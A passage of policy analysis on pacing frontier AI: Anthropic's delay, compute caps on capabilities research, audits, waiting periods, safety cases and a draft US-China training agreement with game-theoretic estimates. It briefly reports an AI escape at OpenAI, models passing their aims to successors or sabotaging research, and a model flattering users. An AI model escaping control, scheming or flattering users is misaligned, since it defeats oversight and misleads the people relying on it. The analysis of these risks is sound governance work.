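None of these estimates measures the safety gained. Anthropic gets six more weeks to secure its systems before it has a new model worth stealing, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But a three-day delay is a poor reason to expect alignment research to catch up, and giving it time to catch up was the main argument for pacing.

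### What rivals did in the same months

| Company | What it held back | What it released, September to November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning in August; work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October; the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, two smaller models, Dots, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model; some launches; full internal use of one model | Claude Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
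| Google | Nothing announced beyond support for the idea | Four Gemini models in seven weeks |

Google's releases were the most conspicuous. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October, when only selected users had access. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. On 29 November, Constantin reports, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap. The next day, Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI improving AI. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in mid-November, about six weeks after its pause ended.

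So no company visibly slowed down because a rival had. But the companies had very little chance to respond, so this doesn't refute the idea that restraint can spread. OpenAI published its account of the September incident on 25 September and resumed work on 1 October, which left its rivals six days. Anthropic's delay began in November, but the public didn't learn of it until the 30th, so Google couldn't have responded by holding back a model on the 18th.

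Release dates are also a poor measure of whether rivals slowed their training, which is the response that would matter. The models that came out in October and November had finished pretraining before then. If Google had reacted to OpenAI's pause by postponing a training run, customers would notice only when a later model was late. The many autumn releases therefore don't show whether companies slowed training without announcing it.

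Anthropic's own delay is the best candidate for a response to reduced competitive pressure. RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn. He also suspected that Chinese developers were falling behind because the American companies had made distillation harder. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down because its competitors had slowed for other reasons. That would support the argument for limits on training, since a company with less to fear from its rivals took more time over safety. This explanation rests on a commenter's guess about motives, though, and Amodei described the decision as proactive.

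Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies acknowledge that slowing down hurts their competitive position. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay published on the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They also defended competition, arguing that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

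### Too weak, or too generous to China

Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe thing is to stop. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said slowing to 85. His main complaint is that the 14-day wait is too short. He argues that if about six generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous ones, two weeks for each gives people little time to understand what they have built.

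Lifland is more welcoming and calls the waiting period useful practice, but he disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The AI Futures Project thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, and it wants AI research to pause as soon as possible.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the pledges. Anthropic tries to stay near the front so that others will copy its safety practices, but doing so also makes others race harder. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify the added racing. Amodei concedes that a company can lead by example from second place, though less effectively.

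Other critics distrust the people making the pledges. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and wants regulation, but he doesn't think the leading company should set everyone's pace. Trent calls pacing a moat, because a slower frontier protects the companies already there. Some of this criticism applies whatever Amodei's motives are. If the leaders all slow down together, their ranking stays the same and their customers have fewer alternatives. That protection weakens, however, if open-weight developers outside the arrangement keep catching up.

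Trump and Bessent have both made the opposite criticism, that American companies will give away their lead. Amodei partly agrees. He rejects a full stop because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep restrictions on chip exports while the United States slows down. Six weeks is short compared with the lead of up to 6 to 12 months that he estimates over Chinese models, so the criticism has little force against what Anthropic has done so far. It is much stronger against the years of delay that Lifland wants, and Lifland himself concludes that a slowdown that long probably needs China's agreement.

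## The proposal to move computing power from research to customers

Anthropic's six-week delay gained little time, mainly because its researchers could keep experimenting. About two weeks before Amodei announced the delay, Dean and Larsen had proposed restraining research. Companies would first publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, then limit the share that goes to capabilities research. Leicht complained the next day that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, and Dean and Larsen's proposal is one of the more specific answers.

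Unlike a pause, the plan is designed to expand deployment. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative example, most of the compute taken from research goes to customers.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

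### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap, stricter than the 19% in the example, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability once AI does most of the work of improving AI. They think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

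The length of the delay depends on how much research slows down when it loses compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 15% and labour stays the same, progress falls to (15/66)^0.45 of its old speed, or about half. But AI agents also run on chips, so if they do nearly all the labour and their compute counts towards the cap, labour shrinks too and progress falls to less than a quarter of its old speed. The cap therefore slows a company more as AI takes over its research, which is when most supporters of pacing want progress to slow.

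Tadepalli also thinks compute has contributed more to Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR's estimate suggests. METR attributed 80% of that acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company will give its researchers more chips as they become more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. If so, a limit on research compute would remove more of the acceleration than METR's figure implies.

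Cutting the share of compute used for research delays a takeoff less when total compute is growing, because the smaller share grows too. Gan's paper on allocating compute assumes that the total doubles every six months and that progress depends on the square root of research compute. Halving the research share at the start of an 18-month takeoff then delays its end by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if the total stayed fixed. By the same formula, cutting the share from 66% to 15% delays the end by about nine months. Even in a much longer takeoff, that cut couldn't cause a delay of more than about 13 months, because after 13 months the company would have about 4.4 times as many chips, and 15% of them would be as many as 66% of its original chips.

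So a year is plausible, but it may be close to the most this cap can achieve while companies keep buying chips this fast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a related reason. In its model, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth in task length. A one-time cut in the research share does not change the later growth rate. The paper acknowledges that its central assumption, that AI will not improve itself ever faster through software alone, is contestable.

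A limit on the amount of compute used for research would last longer than a limit on research's share of compute. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests capping research at 10% of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026, or at zero. A company that doubled its chips would then gain no extra research capacity.

### Auditing the chips

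Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job on its chips, with the type of work, the person or customer responsible, and the time used. The company would convert time on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor would check the account.

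They want companies to publish these figures where a false statement carries a penalty, first in the safety frameworks that California law requires and later in financial reports. A chief executive who might be liable for the figures has a reason to check them. Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule needs an audit like this, because a company could otherwise break the rule using chips that nobody inspects.

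The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities compute. Dean and Larsen include all compute that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that many cases are unclear, but think the exact wording matters little if companies can't gain much capability from work outside the cap.

Their broad definition makes relabelling harder but hinders safety research. Training a model to be honest about its mistakes also makes it more useful, so this work may count towards the cap. Alignment researchers would then compete with everyone else in the company for a much smaller budget.

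In August the AI Futures Project had proposed a way around this problem. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their protected safety research, with limited exceptions, so any company that used the allowance for capabilities would pay for the work and share the benefits with its rivals. However, a company might keep its best models and methods out of published research, which would make the safety work less relevant to the systems that matter. The group suggested starting with 5% of compute for safety research and raising the share to 25% if the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress.

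Customer conversations are also a problem, because a company can train on them. If the share of compute used to serve customers grows from 19% to 51%, the company has more than two and a half times as much customer use to learn from. Dean and Larsen count customer compute towards capabilities when its results feed back into training. Including that compute, the capabilities total in their example is 66% before the change and 20% after it. Under the stricter August proposal, companies would agree not to train on customer data at all and not to buy AI-generated data from outside.

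Dean and Larsen concede that their basic accounting method couldn't withstand a determined attempt to evade a cap. Companies might hide chips, use someone else's or misclassify work, sometimes without their leaders knowing. Dean and Larsen think that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for research might be using 21%. By Tadepalli's formula, its research would then go about 16% faster than it would at 15%, which would matter in a close race but wouldn't undo most of the slowdown. Nobody has yet tried such an audit on a company that wanted to defeat it.

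### Racing under the cap

Unlike a cap on pretraining, a cap on capabilities research would cover the reinforcement learning behind o1 and o3, along with the experiments that led to it.

The plan also changes what a company gives up to do safety work. A company that has reached its cap can't use more chips for capabilities research, so when it runs a safety test it loses some customer revenue but doesn't fall behind in the research race. This is probably the plan's most useful effect on racing pressure. It doesn't apply to safety work that auditors class as capabilities research, nor does it give testers more time. A company could still release a model after a week of testing because a rival was about to launch.

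Frequent reports would also help companies trust one another. A report every two weeks would shorten the hidden period that can break pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though it would show how much research a rival was doing rather than what it had discovered.

Companies would still race under the cap. Each would try to get the most from its 15%, probably by choosing experiments more carefully and dropping work that takes longer to produce results. They would also have a new reason to win customers. A company would need nearly seven chips for each one it used for capabilities research, and the other six or so would have to earn enough to cover their cost. Selling more service would let it buy more chips, which would increase its research allowance. Competition over products, of the kind that produced Grok's image tool, would then help decide which company leads at the frontier.

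Whether this is harmful depends partly on prices. Anthropic's stock-market filing, which Gan cites, states that demand for compute has historically exceeded what was available, so the company could probably sell more service than it does now. But if every leading company nearly tripled its supply at once, prices would probably fall. Lower prices would make cheap open-weight models less appealing and so relieve pressure from outside the agreement, but they would also give companies a reason to spend less on monitoring. In the example, filters against misuse grow from 4% to 11% of compute, but service grows almost as fast, so each customer's use gets about the same protection as before. A cap on research alone wouldn't require companies to devote even that much compute to filters.

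*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes taxes that would dampen both contests. Below a hard cap on total research compute, companies would pay a progressive tax that makes each additional chip used for research cost more than the last. A separate limit on single training runs would guard against evasion. The paper also proposes taxing the deployment of powerful models to slow the loss of jobs. That tax would conflict with Dean and Larsen's aim of moving compute to customers, but it would also give companies less to gain from rushing for market share.

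For governments, moving chips from research to customers has an advantage over shutting them down. Parrack argues that America's large lead in compute also gives it AI workers for the economy and, if needed, the military. Chips that serve customers run those workers, and a government that feared losing to China could order companies to move the chips back to research. Being able to reverse the plan quickly makes it easier to accept at home, but would be a weakness under an international agreement, since each side would know how fast the other could resume research.

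### Should customers or research pay for safety?

Dean and Larsen propose taking compute from research and giving most of it to customers. Gan considers a case where customers might have to give some up. The case assumes the same 18-month takeoff and 75% probability of catastrophe as Gan's model of the race, but involves a single company. The company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A regulator wants more safety research, but customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

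If customers give up computing power at a constant rate, the company can raise safety work to 14.8% of its compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 58%. The probability falls to 51% if the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces the share over time. Early safety work does more good because what researchers learn reduces every later danger. It also takes less from customers, since the company has fewer chips at the start and its models are weaker. If the probability starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

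Taking a percentage point from research instead delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days. Safety researchers get that much more time to learn, so this removes 25% more danger than taking a point from customers. But customers wait longer for better models, and may also wait longer for the chips that research will no longer need after the takeoff.

The answer depends on the size of that second loss. If the freed chips could all serve customers straight away, customers would get 95% of compute after the takeoff, so they would lose a lot from a delay. Gan finds that taking safety compute from customers then causes a smaller loss than taking it from research. If the chips are unsuitable or demand is too weak, customers stay at 45%, and taking it from research causes the smaller loss. The loss is the same from either source when customers would get 63.5% after the takeoff.

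The answer also depends on how much a company already spends on research. When that share is large, losing one percentage point barely slows the company. Above a research share of about 64%, Gan finds that research should pay even if customers could use every freed chip. Dean and Larsen's example happens to start at 64%. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers. Those figures include free users and some safety work, so its true research share could be below 64%. An estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was about half.

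A larger sacrifice also favours taking compute from research, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have less compute left. If the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30% of their service, taking compute from research causes less loss than taking it from customers, whatever happens to the freed chips.

This supports Dean and Larsen's proposal to take compute from capabilities research, at least for companies that spend most of their compute on research. It gives less support to moving that compute to customers. Their example takes 45 points from capabilities research, and only 7 of them go to other research. In Gan's model, safety compute is most valuable at the start, so a regulator worried mainly about catastrophe would want safety to get a much larger share early on. Serving customers gains time and keeps companies solvent, but nobody learns how to control a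 stronger model from it.

The model represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay, so it can't show how companies would compete after a transfer. If customers pay, the research race continues unchanged. Gan also finds that a regulator choosing a fixed rule in advance would gain more from knowing whether safety work advances capabilities than from knowing whether that work is unusually weak. In the tests, not knowing whether safety work advances capabilities can leave the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary, so the dispute about what counts as capabilities research would matter for safety.

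### Waiting periods

Amodei's preferred speed limit would control which models do research rather than how much compute they use. It is a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day experiment, with a wait of 60 to 90 days that would apply only to significantly more capable models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. He also assumes, generously by his own account, that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If companies could update their models freely between major versions, the delays would be shorter.

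The AI Futures Project considers the delayed effect of a waiting period an advantage, because the rule imposes little burden if AI never starts improving itself quickly, so people who doubt that it will can accept the rule. A waiting period also postpones the moment when a new model could sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor. elifland and romeo, who lean slightly towards a cap, were responding to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who would rather block the internal use of dangerous models than reallocate compute.

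Public models near the frontier could weaken a waiting period. Open-weight models are about three months behind the frontier, so by the time a company's researchers got a new model after a 90-day wait, anyone could download one about as good. If the wait were nine months, the researchers would do better to use a competitor's model, unless the rule forbade it. Lifland notes that auditors would have to check for use of competitors' models, and for research that outsiders do with a new model and pass back to the company. A cap on research compute would apply regardless of whose model the researchers used.

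Under a waiting period, companies would keep all their research compute, so using a chip for safety testing would still take it away from capabilities work. A waiting period therefore relieves racing pressure less directly than a cap, although the two can operate together.

### Safety cases

Under a safety-case rule, a company has to convince outside auditors that its model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If it can't, it must stop until it has dealt with their objections. Amodei wants the government to be able to block frontier training and deployment, whether internal or external, when the risk to the public is unacceptable.

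Westover thinks this is the wrong way to pace AI development now, mainly because nobody knows how to make a sound case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies and investors pressed them to approve models, and he expects them to approve dangerous ones. They might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, or block a model for so long that an adversary got ahead.

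Even perfect judgements about deployment would leave other dangers. A thief can steal a company's methods before the company has built anything dangerous. A company that promises to stop once its models become dangerous may also stop too late, and rivals have little reason to believe the promise. Slowing down today is more convincing because it requires an immediate sacrifice. Westover adds that the rule could discourage companies from testing models on tasks where they might misbehave, which would leave everyone knowing less. He would prefer a six-month waiting period, a limit on research compute, or both, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

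The best defence of safety cases comes from the AI Futures Project, Westover's own organisation. In August it called a limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system, if a government could run it competently. A constant cap on research gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and stronger models can help with alignment. A company that catches its model trying to pass on its own aims should withdraw the model and fix the fault. Requiring a safety case gives the company a reason to do this that a research cap does not. It also rewards expensive precautions, such as designs whose reasoning people can read.

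In the group's worked example, the rule is supposed to reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to 40%. Each of three companies could add an average risk of about 1% a month. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Auditors would need to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3% for an event that has never happened, and billions of dollars would depend on their answer.

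OpenAI's escape in September gives some support to both sides. The company's safety case rested on a false assumption, but because OpenAI had written it down, staff knew which part of the argument had failed. They could observe this fault, but a subtle one might have left the written case looking sound.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Westover doesn't reject risk assessment, and the August proposal warned that companies would pressure the assessors. Both approaches create imperfect incentives for companies under racing pressure. A safety-case rule rewards persuasion instead of care if the auditors are weak. A compute cap doesn't reward care, but it applies equally to every company and leaves them less to argue about.

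### Keeping the reallocation in reserve

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes preparing for a similar transfer without starting it yet. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift staff and compute toward spreading existing AI through the economy, making models safer, or protecting society against what new models can do.

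IFP favours waiting because the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's tests showed capabilities growing faster after its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no such acceleration as of August 2026. IFP also fears that a government without a plan would respond to a disaster with a cruder measure, such as a ban on data centres. IFP therefore recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, write the guidelines now. They would cover how companies can move researchers and chips while staying commercially viable.

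The two proposals also differ on disclosure. IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish how they divide their compute, and would reserve legal duties for information about managing risk. Dean and Larsen want penalties for false figures as soon as possible. Voluntary figures might be enough to inform the public, but they would be a weak basis for a threshold that could take away most of a company's research budget, because a company approaching the threshold would have good reason to underreport.

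IFP's plan would leave the race as it is until a company crossed a threshold. It might even speed up the race just before that point, if companies expected the rules to freeze their positions and wanted to be ahead. One of IFP's criteria is that policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and a threshold that stopped only the first company to reach it would meet that test. But the other companies could then catch up, so the rule would also have to apply to them as they approached the threshold.

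## A draft US-China agreement to limit training

A research cap or waiting period imposed by Congress would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei's third step, an agreement with authoritarian governments, would address this, and researchers had drafted one before he called for it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote a fifteen-article agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They want nobody to build superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. They conceded that neither government was worried enough to sign.

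### The limits on training

Article IV sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data first, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs consent from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

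The upper limit is low, at a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 and a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law on frontier models. Scher and colleagues expected models trained below the limit with 2025 methods to be safe, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved.

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many. The draft doesn't try to recall these models. It is based on the view that governments can't stop people from running them but can stop people from improving them much. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement therefore counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it, and can't exceed 10^23 FLOP.

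Controlling chips would make the limits enforceable, at least in principle. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, ten weeks to reach the post-training limit of 10^23, and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore secretly reach the post-training limit, but would need a long time to go far beyond it.

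A developer could still gain a lot within that limit. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 using about 5% of the chip hours it had used to train V3. If the FLOP were also about 5% of V3's, R1's post-training took about 1.5 × 10^23, slightly over the draft's limit. The true figure may be lower, because chips do fewer operations per hour while a model is writing out its attempts. So the limit is close to the amount of training that turned an ordinary chatbot into a rival to o1.

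Inspectors could refuse a run of that size, but they wouldn't hear about runs below 10^22 FLOP. Article IV also limits each run separately, without a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Another article bans training methods designed to evade the limits. That ban might apply to a developer who split one large run into many small ones, but someone would have to notice the split.

### Research and the routes left open

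A limit on FLOP weakens as methods improve, so the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Signatories couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

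Companies could keep selling existing models from monitored data centres. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. A technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

| Way to compete | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Closed above 10^24 FLOP |
| Post-training of existing models | Closed above 10^23 FLOP per run, free below 10^22 |
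| Better training methods and better chips | Closed, if inspectors can detect secret research |
| AI built for one application | Open |
| Better prompts and better software around a model | Open |
| Running existing models for longer or in larger teams | Open |
| More chips | Open, unless both governments agree to limit production |
| Prices, features and release dates | Open |

The draft agreement would stop companies from using the methods behind reasoning models to get past the limits of pretraining. Companies would have few new general models to test, so the pressure that cut o3's testing to days would mostly disappear. They would still compete over products, and the draft sets no safety standard for small updates, like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, or for loosening a model's rules, as happened with Grok.

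The draft agreement lets companies keep running existing models, and this gap has become more serious since 2025. Scher and colleagues allowed it because the models of August 2025 weren't obviously able to advance superintelligence just by running. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of Anthropic's research. A company could obey every training limit while thousands of AI agents searched for better methods, and inspectors who interview researchers might never learn of it. The inspectors would have to check what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder than checking whether anyone was training a new one.

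### How long a government has to respond

Governments have their own reasons to race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common view among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence wins, because they will use it for strategic gain. A promise to limit training won't reassure a government that believes this.

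The draft relies on inspection, backed by force. Signatories could answer a violation with sanctions, cyber sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its larger clusters or make them permanently unusable, whereas Japan kept its fleet when it left the Washington treaty.

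These threats help only if a government learns of a violation in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends the earlier model of competing companies to two countries to estimate how much time the government would have. In the model, the follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month.

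If the leader halts, diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. It therefore takes longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research goes at a constant speed,

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where the lead is in months and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Diffusion then supplies u / (1 + u), or 80%, of its initial progress. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, the figure is 81%.

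Gan inferred the 81%, which nobody has measured, by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgement of 12 months. In the simplified version, with the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%.

If both countries halt training, the gap between their AI systems stays the same, but each country keeps adding chips, which in the model doubles the speed of research every year. If the follower secretly resumes training at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. By then the leader has less than half as long to respond, even though its lead appears unchanged.

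### Why cooperation stops at month 18.9

Gan then asks when two governments would sign and comply, using invented payoffs.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If monitors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. If the probability of being caught in time is p, cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Pausing is worth 2.5, which is more than cheating when p is above about 32%, so monitors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat.

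The chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the intensity of monitoring. As w shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more intense monitoring, which raises the cost. Neither country will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing. With Gan's figure for the cost of monitoring, the cost reaches that limit when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

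Cooperation could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it would never begin if monitoring cost twice as much. With a two-month delay in restarting after a discovery, cooperation would end sooner, in month 10.9. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend cooperation to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

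### Racing pressure inside an agreement

Even when monitoring is just good enough to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of not being caught. Both countries can also sign and then race, because each does better by racing if it expects the other to cheat. A government that distrusts its rival might start a secret programme for defensive reasons. Safety work would be most likely to suffer there, because the programme would have no outside auditors and strong reasons to hurry.

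A government could also respond within the rules by buying more chips, so that it could restart quickly. But those chips would speed up a secret programme just as much, so each purchase leaves the other side with less time to respond. Gan's model assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the governments do, so it leaves out this kind of competition. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses the problem by letting the two governments limit annual chip production and by restricting research into better chips. If compute stopped growing, the response time would stop shrinking. But either government could block the production limit, and the one with fewer chips might not want to stay behind.

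An agreement is harder to keep between countries that are nearly equal. In the main example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and might do research 1.9 times as fast, which would put the Chinese company's own research at a little over half the American speed. Gan's nearest cases are 42%, where cooperation lasts two and a half months, and 71%, where it can't start.

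### What the result depends on

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because it depends on payoffs and a cost of monitoring that Gan chose. Gan also assumed that monitors never raise false alarms and that a country can't stop cheating once it starts. The leader could cheat too, and Gan assumed that the follower would then have 12 months to respond. If that period also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

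The payoffs also imply less danger than Gan's scenario, in which one country developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the scenario's figures, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody. An agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after some safety research has made a race more survivable. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the leader's threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation ends almost immediately.

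The most questionable assumption is that a country loses something important when its rival overtakes it during the pause. In the main example, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. So the follower gains from cheating only if it can use a temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack. A government convinced that all that matters is who builds such AI first would have less reason to fear a secret advance by a weaker rival.

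### When domestic limits raise global risk

Gan uses the same model to test limits that the leading country imposes on itself while the follower races. Gan calculates the chance of a catastrophe anywhere under two assumptions: either the country that finishes first somehow ends the danger from the other, or both carry on until they finish.

| Leader's policy | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe, if both carry on |
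|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Waiting period before new models do research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |

If the leader had no rival, the risk ceiling would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the waiting period would cut it to 68%. When there is a rival, both measures make the world more dangerous in the first calculation, because they slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower then nearly catches up, and two countries instead of one spend months running very dangerous systems. A cap on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period, so the follower spends less time at the most dangerous levels.

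This result favors Dean and Larsen's cap over the waiting periods and safety cases that others prefer. But it depends heavily on assuming that the winner can make the loser's AI safe. In the second calculation, the cap makes no difference and the waiting period helps slightly. The follower also never slows down in response to the leader's restraint, and its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's.

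An agreement adds little in the first year. In the first calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 27% with a mutual 12-month pause and 29% if the leader pauses alone. A mutual pause can last longer, though, because a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. A mutual pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7%, but even after that pause the risk is still 79% if both countries carry on until they finish.

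### Slowing down without China

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and he wants to use that time to slow down. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is far too soon for a halt of decades.

Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has nine times as much compute as China. If two companies' models were equally good, an American company with 3.5 times its rival's compute could match the rival's speed with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety and customers. If China put half its compute into research and an American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI for the economy and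 the military.

Slowing down may also have fewer drawbacks than it seems. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose no time overall. It would also give American companies time to protect their models and methods from spies. Without that protection, China could close much of the gap overnight by stealing them, whether or not anyone slowed down.

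But national totals may be the wrong measure. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China only needs enough chips in one place for one company to keep up. It judged that China could match the clusters of about 100,000 chips then used for the largest American training runs, and possibly clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. It also expected a frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, which would favour the United States again. A nine-to-one national advantage is therefore better evidence that the United States can use more AI than that it has the best model.

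The Trump administration opposes slowing down because it fears this would help China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) defends the president's instincts. Trump softened a little in November, when Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails" if they didn't leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation. Bessent's objection that the Chinese won't pause applies to a unilateral slowdown. If inspectors could show that China had paused too, his objection would become an argument for an agreement.

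Amodei and the administration agree that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter, and how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If he is right, governments could safely move more slowly. But racing pressure depends on what officials believe, and many believe that whichever country gets there first will win.

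### What China wants, and whether its companies are racing

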